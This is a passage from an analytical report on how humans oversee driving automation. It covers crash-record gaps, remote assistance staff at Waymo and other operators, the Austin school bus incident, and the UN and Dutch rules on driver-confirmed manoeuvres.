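In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) gives two of the reasons. At least 20 cars had crashed after receiving the update, and when NHTSA tested the update with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began.

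The test is stronger evidence than the crash count. Twenty crashes among some two million cars is consistent with the update having failed or having prevented many others. The test result directly contradicts the idea that the update made warnings start sooner, at least for drivers whose camera is covered. It doesn't show how much the update helped when the camera had a clear view.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers of the updated cars look at the road more.

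### A driver who overrode the system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system that also drives on city streets. In June 2026, a Tesla that had been using it left the road near Houston and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

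*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026) says that the driver's use of the accelerator suggests the software was not at fault. NHTSA is also investigating the crash, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026). The pedal data don't show why the driver pressed the accelerator, for instance whether they mistook it for the brake.

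The crash is a reminder that human control can also introduce errors. It also shows how much investigators depend on what a car records. They were able to tell the public within about a month what the driver had done because they had data on the accelerator. To do the same after a lane change that the driver had approved, they would need equivalent data on the approval.

### Why an approval may leave no trace

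To establish that a crash followed a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, an investigator needs to know that the car made a proposal, that the driver accepted it, and when. The two Fords stored data in several places, none of them well suited to this:

| Record | Time covered before the crash | What happened in the two crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | 5 seconds | Worked in both |
| Driver monitoring module | 5 seconds | Worked in both |
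| BlueCruise module | 2 seconds | Recorded nothing in San Antonio |
| Continuous data sent to Ford | Up to the whole trip | Stopped 5½ minutes before the San Antonio crash and missed the Philadelphia trip |

Suppose a driver presses a button to approve a lane change. The car indicates for three seconds, then starts to move across and hits a motorcycle two or three seconds later. The driver pressed the button five or six seconds before impact, before any of the three onboard records begins.

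NHTSA has since extended the required length of crash recordings from five seconds to 20, which would be long enough. But the NTSB points out that the rule still requires no data on driving automation, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to require some. Even the NTSB's list of what cars should record doesn't explicitly include proposals or the driver's answers. Adding them would be simple, since the car has to process the answer anyway. A record of where drivers looked between the prompt and their answer would also help distinguish informed approval from approval given without checking.

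NHTSA's crash database can also miss crashes that manufacturers don't know about. Manufacturers must report a serious crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it, but only once they learn of the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. The NTSB knew about that crash only because a state police officer had asked whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise.

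From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 crash reports, about 85% of the total, while nine manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. Much of that difference probably reflects how manufacturers find out about crashes, since Tesla's cars report many of them automatically. The totals are therefore a poor guide to whose cars are safer.

If a search of these records found no crash after a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the prompts might be working, such crashes might be too rare to have appeared yet, or they might have happened without anyone recording the approval. The absence would therefore be weak evidence that the prompts work. If ten such crashes had occurred and each had a 5% chance of leaving a record of the approval, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the approvals would appear in the records.

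### Crashes that did not happen

Better records would still leave investigators with a one-sided sample. They study cases in which both the car and the driver failed, because a driver who catches the car's error usually prevents the crash. The NTSB found inattention in every Level 2 crash it had investigated, but this doesn't mean that drivers are usually inattentive. Nobody knows, for example, how many BlueCruise drivers have noticed a stationary car ahead and braked.

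The same number of crashes can come from very different levels of oversight. Drivers of one car model might refuse 990 of the 1,000 unsafe manoeuvres it proposes, while drivers of another refuse ten of 20. If every erroneous approval leads to a collision, investigators will find ten crashes for each model, even though drivers stopped 99% of the unsafe manoeuvres in the first and only half in the second.

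Crash investigations are much better at explaining how supervision fails than at measuring how often it fails. A single crash can prove that a monitoring system can rate a driver as attentive while he looks at a screen for four out of five seconds. Engineers can fix that weakness without knowing how common it is.

### Crash rates and insurance claims

Researchers need to include cars that didn't crash to find out whether partial automation makes driving safer overall. A 2024 IIHS study did so for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. As the NTSB summarises it, the study compared cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, it did not find a lower crash rate in the cars with Level 2 systems.

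NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the March 2026 hearing that these systems are mainly a convenience, WDBO reports. The IIHS result supports her view because it provides no evidence of a safety benefit, but it is weaker evidence that the systems have no effect at all while in use.

A system's effect on crashes is hard to detect in a car's overall crash rate, partly because drivers use the system for only some of their miles. Suppose they have it on for 20% of their miles, mostly on easy motorways where only 10% of their crashes would otherwise happen. If the system halved the crash rate on those miles, the car's overall rate would fall by just 5%. A study comparing cars with and without the system would need roughly 6,000 crashes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the system instead doubled the crash rate on those miles, the overall rate would rise by 10%,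 which a small study could also easily miss.

Buyers of cars with Level 2 systems may also differ from other buyers in age, income or how far they drive. Careful buyers could make the system look better than it is, and buyers who chose it because they drive long hours could make it look worse. The cars in the study are now old. Newer systems do more of the driving and may monitor drivers better, and these changes could have opposite effects on the crash rate.

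Insurance claims could provide larger samples. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, compares claims for cars with and without particular features. Claims include many minor collisions that never appear in police reports, such as the scrapes a badly judged lane change might cause. But an insurer usually knows only what equipment a car has, not whether the automation was on at the time or whether the driver had approved the manoeuvre.

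Comparing cars with and without Level 2 systems cannot isolate the effect of confirmation, because the cars differ in much more than the prompt. A better test would be possible if a manufacturer removed the prompt from existing cars in a software update. Researchers could compare side-collision claims for the same cars before and after, using a similar model that kept the prompt to account for changes in traffic and weather. If the manufacturer also shared how often drivers had refused proposals, they could estimate how many extra collisions to expect if those refusals had been preventing crashes. A rise in claims of about that size would be good evidence that the prompt had protected people. If claims stayed level, either the refusals had mostly concerned safe manoeuvres or the software was preventing the unsafe ones by itself.

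## Remote staff who answer a driverless car's questions

A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel to approve its manoeuvres, so its operator employs remote staff to help when the software's confidence is low. Companies log these exchanges, whereas a driver's button press may leave no record for crash investigators. Investigators were therefore able to publish the exact question a Waymo car sent from a street in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and the wrong answer a person gave.

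### How the car gets an answer

*Remote assistance* means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice from elsewhere, without steering it. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, likens its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's agents deal with a car only when it sends a request.

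Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. Together with a letter from Waymo to the US senator Edward Markey, it describes roughly this sequence:

1. The software is unsure which lane the cones close, and sends a question.
2. The question goes to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video.
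4. The agent answers, for example by indicating the closed lane. In harder cases, the agent can propose a path.
5. The software compares the answer with current conditions, then follows it, waits or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool, and the next question may come from a different car.

In one of Waymo's examples of the fifth step, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

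A remote agent has less power than a driver with a confirm button. The car's software keeps working on the problem after it sends a question, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. If the agent is slow to reply, the car may already have proceeded, whereas a car that needs a driver's approval would wait for it.

Two other companies use something closer to a confirmation prompt. According to their letters to Markey, Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace, and May Mobility's agents can approve choices that take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. In both cases, the software still decides whether the approved plan is safe to carry out.

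Remote staff can rarely move a car themselves. Tesla lets its operators drive one at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had never used it outside training. When a Waymo car was in the way after a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to drive it into a parking garage (Axios, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026).

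### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms (signs that swing out from the side of the bus) extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a bus showing these signals. The street had no central divider, so the rule also applied to oncoming traffic.

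NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video, of an unoccupied Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed in the lane next to the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".

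The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the stopped bus in all, including the Waymo car. There was no crash.

The NTSB gives the order of events but doesn't explain why the software sent the question. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted it. If the software took those cars as a sign that the bus was inactive, drivers breaking the law may have misled both the car and the agent.

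The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it has published nothing about what the agent could see, how long they had or why they answered "No". The inquiry could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing the root cause before the investigators had finished.

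Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses had a different cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes set off again because the software determined that they were in the bus's way. A software release in August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November, eight weeks before the agent gave the wrong answer.

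The correction didn't end the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into the recall because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. The agency has not yet identified their causes. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also examining a case from 25 March. Nothing published so far shows how many of these cases involved a remote agent.

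### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies. Their answers are the best public description of this work, although they are self-reported. The table combines the companies' letters with figures from his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | Where the staff work | One-way signal delay | Training and hours |
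|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | Coursework, shadowing and assisted practice; 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Simulations, then supervised work with vehicles; a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | About 60 days of training |
| Nuro | United States, sites not named | 200 ms | Structured programme, few details |
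| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Classroom, driving and simulated cases; about 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Tests for each type of request, repeated every six months; nine-hour shifts |
| Zoox | United States, sites not named | At worst 333 ms | Follows California's rules, with extra training after changes |

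Only Waymo said how many agents it has on duty. It has about 70 worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. About half of the agents work in the Philippines.

None of the seven disclosed how often its vehicles request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number was "not material" to judging the software, partly because so many requests resolve themselves. May Mobility objected that companies count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional said only that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These percentages don't show whether its cars need less help overall.

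Waymo's staffing figures hardly narrow down how often remote staff answer its cars' questions. The cars drive about four million miles a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and all 70 agents worked without pause, they could give one answer for every three miles driven. If they were busy 1% of the time, they would give one every 280 miles.

Waymo told California's utilities regulator that during a power cut in San Francisco, its cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes in situations where they couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Public figures like this are rare, but this one covers a single exceptional event, so it can't be used to estimate ordinary demand. It does show that many cars can need help at the same time, which is when agents would be under most pressure to answer quickly.

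The companies said even less about mistakes. Markey asked about every crash, near miss or disengagement to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional said there had been no such crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla didn't answer the question. Aurora repeated that its staff only give advice, while Zoox referred to its public crash reports. Waymo wrote its letter five weeks after the agent's wrong answer in Austin but didn't mention the incident. The NTSB made the incident public two weeks after the letter.

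Markey concluded that the industry showed "a stunning lack of transparency". He asked NHTSA to investigate. He also planned a bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, signal delays and reporting, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes his main worries as safety, national security and privacy.

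His complaint about the missing figures is justified, but his concerns about delays and licences do little to explain the Austin incident. He cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has found an equivalent limit for remote assistance. Waymo argues that the delay matters less when the car does the driving. This is surely right for a parked bus, whose stop arms look the same 250 milliseconds later. The time a person takes to answer is a bigger problem, because at 35 mph a car covers about four metres in 250 milliseconds but 78 metres in five seconds.

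Markey also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence. Waymo requires agents in the Philippines to hold a local licence instead, but this agent was in Michigan. The prompt was about what was visible rather than what Texas law required.

### Why the software accepted a wrong answer

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances.

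They are more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can wait. But if the car asks whether a bus has active signals because its software is unsure, the software has little basis for rejecting the answer. If the answer is wrong, the car could avoid hitting a child it had detected and still break a law meant to protect children who might suddenly run out.

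The Waymo car had at least treated the bus as a reason to stop. Software could give that first judgement more weight, because a wrong "no" sends an empty taxi past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "yes" only makes it wait a little longer.

A second agent could catch a careless answer but would help less when the pictures are misleading, because both agents could misread them in the same way.

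### The agent and the driver compared

A remote agent is better placed than a driver to give *informed approval* in some respects and worse placed in others.

| Condition | Driver answering a prompt | Remote agent |
|---|---|---|
| Has checked the traffic | Can use the mirrors and windows, and may have followed the traffic for miles | Sees camera views and can rewind, but joins without context |
| Understands what the car will do | Sees the proposed manoeuvre | May see only a question of fact |
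| Has enough time | Must decide while the car is moving | Often answers while the car is stationary |
| Adds independent information | Can see what the sensors miss | Interprets pictures from the car's own cameras |
| Can refuse without penalty | Accepts a short delay | Faces no delay personally, but the employer may measure speed |

Remote agents' main advantage over drivers is that answering questions is their whole job. They don't have films to distract them, and several companies ban personal phones from the workspace. Waymo's agents also don't have to watch an uneventful road, so research on fading vigilance applies less to them. Habituation may be a bigger risk for agents, because they can answer far more questions in a shift than a driver would on a commute.

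An agent who joins when the car is already stuck has to work out the scene without having seen what led up to it. Rewinding the video can restore some of the context, but it takes time, and Waymo judges agents on both correctness and handling time. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has had more training. That gives agents a strong reason to be right, but it could discourage them from admitting doubt or error.

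The work is also varied. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Agents who switch between such different tasks may need longer to understand each new scene. Waymo limits this problem by giving the most complex incidents to a specialised team in the United States.

The agent's dependence on the car's cameras is harder to overcome. A remote agent can recognise something that the software has misinterpreted, but if glare or a passing vehicle hides the stop arms from the cameras, the agent can't see them either.

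Agents are also in no physical danger. Fear of a crash probably makes drivers look more carefully, as the difference between simulators and real roads suggests. But the drivers in the BlueCruise crashes were in danger and still failed to brake, so personal risk doesn't guarantee attention. A calm agent with time to look may well do better than a frightened driver.

The weakest point in this oversight may be the staff's understanding of what the car will do. Zoox says its staff can see a car's planned next move. The Austin prompt, as the NTSB quotes it, contains no indication that answering "No" would send the car past the bus. The agent may have known this from training, or may have thought they were only labelling an object.

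### Carelessness, poor pictures or a bad question

If the agent had simply accepted the suggestion in the prompt, the answer would have been "Yes", and the car would presumably have stayed where it was. The mistake therefore doesn't look like ordinary automation bias. The agent could still have answered out of habit if most buses in such questions have their signals off. After answering "No" for 50 of these buses, an agent may give the same answer for the next bus after only a brief glance.

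Poor pictures are another possible explanation. The weather was clear, but the car was facing roughly east about half an hour after sunrise, so low sun could have made the bus hard to see. The cars passing the bus also drove between it and the Waymo car and could have blocked the view. However, the NTSB mentions neither glare nor a blocked view, and the stop arms should have been easier to see because they were on the side of the bus that faced the oncoming lanes.

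The passing cars may also have influenced the agent directly. People often judge whether they may go by watching other drivers, so an agent who saw car after car pass the bus could easily have concluded that the bus's signals were off.

The prompt "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. If the interface offered only yes and no, the agent also couldn't say that the picture was unclear. Making people vouch for a fact looked promising in the Ulm experiment with a "lane free" button, but the Austin agent had to do the same and got the fact wrong. A clearer prompt might read "Are red lights flashing or stop signs extended?", allow the answer "can't tell", and state that the car will drive past if the answer is no.

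Waymo could easily test these explanations, since it already trains agents on recordings of real events. It could show the Austin recording to 100 agents who don't know the case, giving half the original question and half a clearer one. If nearly everyone in both groups answered correctly, the original mistake was probably an individual lapse. If many in both groups got it wrong, the pictures would be the likely cause. If mistakes were common only with the original question, its wording would be the likely cause. Repeating the test after a long series of inactive buses would show whether habit matters.

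The agent's response time would also help, but only together with the video. A reply after one second would suggest that the agent only glanced at the video, or that the view was so clear that the agent felt no need to look longer. A reply after 20 seconds would make a reflexive answer less likely, and poor pictures or a confusing question more likely.

Based on the evidence now public, a poorly designed question seems at least as plausible a cause as a careless agent, and both could easily have contributed. But outsiders can inspect only the question's wording, which may make it look more important than it was.

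One case shows that a trained person can give a wrong answer about a stationary bus in daylight and that the software may act on it, but not how often this happens. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week, but it hasn't said how many involve an agent.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record drivers who pass illegally, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. A wrong answer in a city without such cameras might never become public.

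Waymo's logs could fill much of this gap. For every question about a school bus, reviewers could compare the agent's answer with the recorded video and count how often agents let a car go when it should have stayed stopped. When the Waymo car's footage was unclear, they would need footage from another source, such as the bus's own cameras. NHTSA could request the same comparison in its recall query, starting with the incidents after the software correction.

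## How manufacturers, regulators and safety raters have treated confirmation

A Waymo car sends a request for human help when its software has low confidence. Makers of cars with drivers have often instead required drivers to confirm manoeuvres while a feature was new, and dropped the requirement once they trusted the software more.

### Prompts in cars on sale

Tesla launched Navigate on Autopilot in October 2018. The feature chose motorway lanes and proposed lane changes to overtake or to reach an exit, and drivers had to confirm each change with the indicator stalk. Tesla said at launch that later versions would let customers waive this step, and in April 2019 it made the prompt optional. With the prompt off, the car notified the driver before changing lanes, which left the driver a short time to cancel.

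Tesla reported at the time that customers had driven more than 66 million miles with the feature and completed more than nine million of its suggested lane changes. People trying out the new option had driven over half a million miles without confirming lane changes. These figures don't measure what confirmation had achieved, because the nine million leaves out every suggestion that a driver refused. At the same rate of about one lane change every seven miles, the testers would have made about 68,000 lane changes. If one in 10,000 was unsafe, they would have met about seven, too few to show whether dropping the prompt made any difference.

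Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tried the optional version in May 2019. Its testers found that the car cut in front of others without leaving enough space, and they often had to intervene. They thought supervising the feature was harder than changing lanes themselves. This was one team's experience with software that Tesla has long since replaced, but their account describes the bad lane changes that Tesla's totals leave out.

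Tesla took a similar course at traffic lights. From April 2020, its cars could slow down for every light, even a green one, and continued only if the driver pressed the accelerator or the gear stalk. Later that year, Tesla stopped requiring this confirmation when the car was following another vehicle through a green light. Refusing a lane change has little consequence for the driver, but a car that stops at a green light annoys the drivers behind and may get hit by one of them. Drivers therefore had good reason to press at nearly every green light, and habits form through this kind of repetition.

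General Motors seems to have skipped confirmation. Its Super Cruise system gained driver-commanded lane changes in 2021 models and system-initiated ones in 2022 models. By the time researchers filmed drivers on public roads, the system was initiating most lane changes.

BMW kept the prompt but changed how drivers answer it. From 2023, its 5 Series could propose a lane change on German motorways, and the driver could accept by looking in the side mirror. This is the only one of these designs in which drivers approve a manoeuvre by checking the traffic.

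### UN rules that required the driver's agreement

European rules gave carmakers less freedom to drop the prompt. UN Regulation 79, on steering, distinguished between systems that change lanes on the driver's command, systems that propose a change and wait for confirmation, and systems that change lanes without either. It set detailed requirements only for the first kind, so drivers had to start the lane change. It also limited lane-change systems to motorway-like roads, a restriction the next regulation lifted, according to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way*.

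That next regulation, UN Regulation 171, has been in force since 22 September 2024. In it, UNECE allowed driver-commanded manoeuvres, which it calls "driver-initiated", and driver-confirmed ones. A driver-commanded manoeuvre must be "explicitly commanded by the driver without prior request by the system". For a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the driver must have "acknowledged the system's intention", and if the driver does not confirm, "the system shall not initiate the manoeuvre". The clauses do not specify how the driver must confirm, whether by pressing a button, moving a stalk or looking in a mirror.

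UNECE holds the software to a higher standard when the system proposes a manoeuvre than when the driver commands it. The system must aim not to propose anything that would break traffic rules, whereas the driver is responsible for following the rules in a manoeuvre they command. The system must also allow for an unseen car in the next lane, and the speed it must assume for that car is ten per cent higher for a driver-confirmed lane change than for a driver-commanded one, up to the same cap of 130 km/h. UNECE evidently did not expect drivers to catch every problem when they confirm a manoeuvre.

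The regulation also has rules on attention, which apply however the manoeuvre starts. If a driver looks away continuously, the car must react by these deadlines:

- after 5 seconds, a request to look at the road
- after 8 seconds, a stronger warning that includes sound or vibration
- after 13 seconds, an instruction to take over the driving
- after 18 seconds, the start of an automatic stop

At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 metres in 18 seconds. The system may not begin a manoeuvre while one of these warnings is active or when it has detected that the driver is disengaged. The original text doesn't say how long a driver must look away to count as disengaged. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal to set the limit at more than two seconds, which UNECE's working party on automated vehicles sent for a vote in November. A driver could still read a phone, glance up for a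 fifth of a second and approve, unless the manufacturer has chosen a stricter test.

This first version mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres, but the section meant for their general requirements contained only the word "Reserved". UNECE members later deleted the references so that nobody would misread them as permission. The vote was 41 to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The first major revision of Regulation 171, the *01 series of amendments*, came into force on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). An early draft, since superseded, was meant to cover both system-initiated manoeuvres and driving without reminders to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 171 now allows hands-free driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h.

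### The 02 series

The second revision, the *02 series*, removes the need for approval on a much larger scale. UNECE's working party endorsed it in January 2026. Member countries adopted it in June (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Such amendments take effect after six months unless a blocking minority of countries objects (European Commission, 2025). The 02 series will apply in the EU from early January 2027, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026), an Italian account of the European dispute.

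The European Transport Safety Council's *Briefing* (2026) describes what the change permits. The council (ETSC) is a campaign group in Brussels that opposes the change. The Netherlands has given Tesla an exemption that permits even more, shown in the last row of the table.

| | Motorways | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 171 as first adopted | The driver commands or confirms; hands on the wheel | The driver commands or confirms; hands on the wheel |
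| 02 series | The car may decide; hands may be off | The car may decide; hands on the wheel |
| Dutch approval of Tesla's system | The car may decide; hands may be off up to 130 km/h | The car may decide; hands may be off |

Under the 02 series, manufacturers may still ask drivers to confirm manoeuvres, but they no longer have to. Keeping hands on the wheel partly substitutes for confirmation, because the driver can resist a bad lane change sooner. But a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without making a decision about the manoeuvre, and on the Swedish test track at least seven drivers hit an obstacle while holding the wheel.

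At the same June session, UNECE members adopted the first global rules for fully automated cars, which also take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). ETSC asks why regulators are expanding systems that behave like automated cars but need constant supervision when rules are ready for cars that don't need it.

### Objections to dropping confirmation

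The industry had wanted system-initiated manoeuvres from early on. In March 2024, AVERE, which represents the electric vehicle industry in Europe, proposed including them (*DCAS*, 2024). ETSC published its main reply, *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024), that September. In it, ETSC's automation specialist accepts that a car should act without asking in an emergency, such as by steering to the hard shoulder when the driver has fallen unconscious, but he objects to lane changes that the car makes for convenience while the driver remains responsible for them.

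Mütze's evidence is mostly about supervision in general. He cites NTSB findings that drivers relied too heavily on Autopilot before fatal crashes, and a study by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers accustomed to such systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the assistance on as when driving manually. He also discusses a study that reported that Tesla drivers did not trust Autopilot too much, and explained that Autopilot made mistakes often enough to keep them alert. As Mütze points out, supervision would then be safest with a system that regularly fails, and no regulator could require that.

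This evidence supports ETSC's case against hands-free driving better than its case for confirmation, because inattentive drivers may also approve unsafe manoeuvres. The prompt still protects drivers who don't answer it. Another good argument for confirmation is that a car that waits for approval gives drivers time to intervene. ETSC believes that when a car acts without approval at a roundabout or a pedestrian crossing, drivers have little or no chance to override it unless they already have a foot on the brake and react very quickly.

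Some governments also have doubts. When the 02 series came up in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was any evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. That doesn't answer China's question about what had happened on the road. The chair of the working party then invited all countries to send safety data. Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but kept its reservations about hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres. The United Kingdom and Japan have asked for a pause in the rule-making while countries gain experience with the systems already allowed, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe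 towards a road safety cliff edge*.

The American insurers' institute IIHS takes a similar view to ETSC. In March 2024, it began rating the safeguards of partly automated cars, and one of its criteria is that the driver must initiate or confirm every automated lane change. Of the first 14 systems, none was rated "good" and 11 were rated "poor". The ratings also cover other safeguards, including driver monitoring, so a poor rating doesn't mean that a car changes lanes without the driver's approval. The ratings assess design, and IIHS did not measure whether drivers who confirm lane changes stop more of the unsafe ones.

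### The case for watching the driver's eyes

The opposing argument is that a camera provides a useful check throughout the drive, while a driver can press a button without looking. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, relied on monitoring when it approved Tesla's system, and its public explanation states that continuous strict monitoring makes the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". BMW's simulator research supports part of the argument, because drivers looked along the car's path more when the car waited for their glances than when it waited for a button press.

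But both that research and BMW's production cars required drivers to look where other traffic might come from. Under the 02 series, the system checks that the driver is looking ahead, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). A driver can pass this check by watching the lorry in front, without seeing a motorcycle in the next lane. Under the original regulation, manufacturers specify which areas matter for the driving task and when, so a company could choose to count only looking at the mirror just before a lane change, but the regulation doesn't require this.

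The evidence for gaze monitoring is therefore good for one version but weak for the version the rules describe. ETSC's own objection, that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, applies to both versions and also to confirmation, since a button is even worse at detecting a wandering mind.

Both sides could draw on research from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. UNECE's list of working papers shows that the centre presented tests of Level 2 cars to the drafting group in April 2025, a study of how well driver monitoring works in May, and studies of how drivers react and whether they can control the car in July. The most useful paper on confirmation may be a December 2025 proposal on reporting system-initiated manoeuvres that happen while the driver is disengaged. Such reports would show how often a prompt might have made a difference. They would also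 need to record whether each manoeuvre was safe in order to show whether a prompt would have made a difference.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers through junctions and roundabouts and changes lanes by itself. The driver may let go of the wheel but must keep supervising. Because the UN rules didn't allow this combination, RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. Ford and BMW had earlier obtained exemptions for hands-free driving, but only on motorways. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objects that Tesla's system appears to go beyond even the 02 series.

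RDW examined the system for more than a year and a half on a test track and public roads, and concluded that correct use of such a system improves road safety. That conclusion assumes correct use, but the dispute is about whether people will keep supervising properly once the novelty has worn off. In a letter to ministers, ETSC asked how RDW had assessed overreliance "over months of ordinary use, not on a test track". ETSC also complains that the test criteria and results are not public.

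By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to the Dutch authorities quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. This record is reassuring about frequent, obvious failures, but it is weak evidence about deaths, because Dutch roads see roughly one per 200 million kilometres and ordinary drivers would probably have caused none over the same distance. An unsafe lane change that the driver stopped in time might also not count as a "relevant" incident, although it would be very informative about oversight.

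Critics have some road evidence of their own. In July 2026, the Belgian safety group Johanna.be tried the system in 30 km/h zones in Brussels. SicurAUTO.it reports that it exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, averaging 44 km/h, and tried to overtake cyclists in streets where they have priority. The high speeds may partly reflect a setting that, at the time, let drivers exceed the limit by up to 50%, or up to 45 km/h in a 30 zone. The system also often displayed the wrong limit. The attempts to overtake cyclists are more relevant to confirmation, because a prompt would have given the driver a chance to refuse before the car moved.

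ETSC also points to two American investigations of Tesla's system. One concerns nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. The other began after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. RDW replies that the European and American versions of the software differ and are not directly comparable. That is a fair reason not to apply the American crash figures to Europe, but it is less persuasive about driver supervision, because European drivers have the same difficulty as American ones in supervising a machine that is usually right.

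On 3 November, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, cut the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10% and made the offset reset to zero at each start. On 16 November, it added earlier attention warnings and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

ETSC argues that any offset breaks the UN rule, which bans letting the driver set a "default offset" above the speed limit. Tesla resets the offset at each start, which makes it look less like a default, but a driver can still set it once and exceed the limit for the whole trip. The setting resembles the switch that turned off the prompts in Navigate on Autopilot, because both let the driver approve many later actions before seeing the circumstances of any of them.

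### The vote in Brussels

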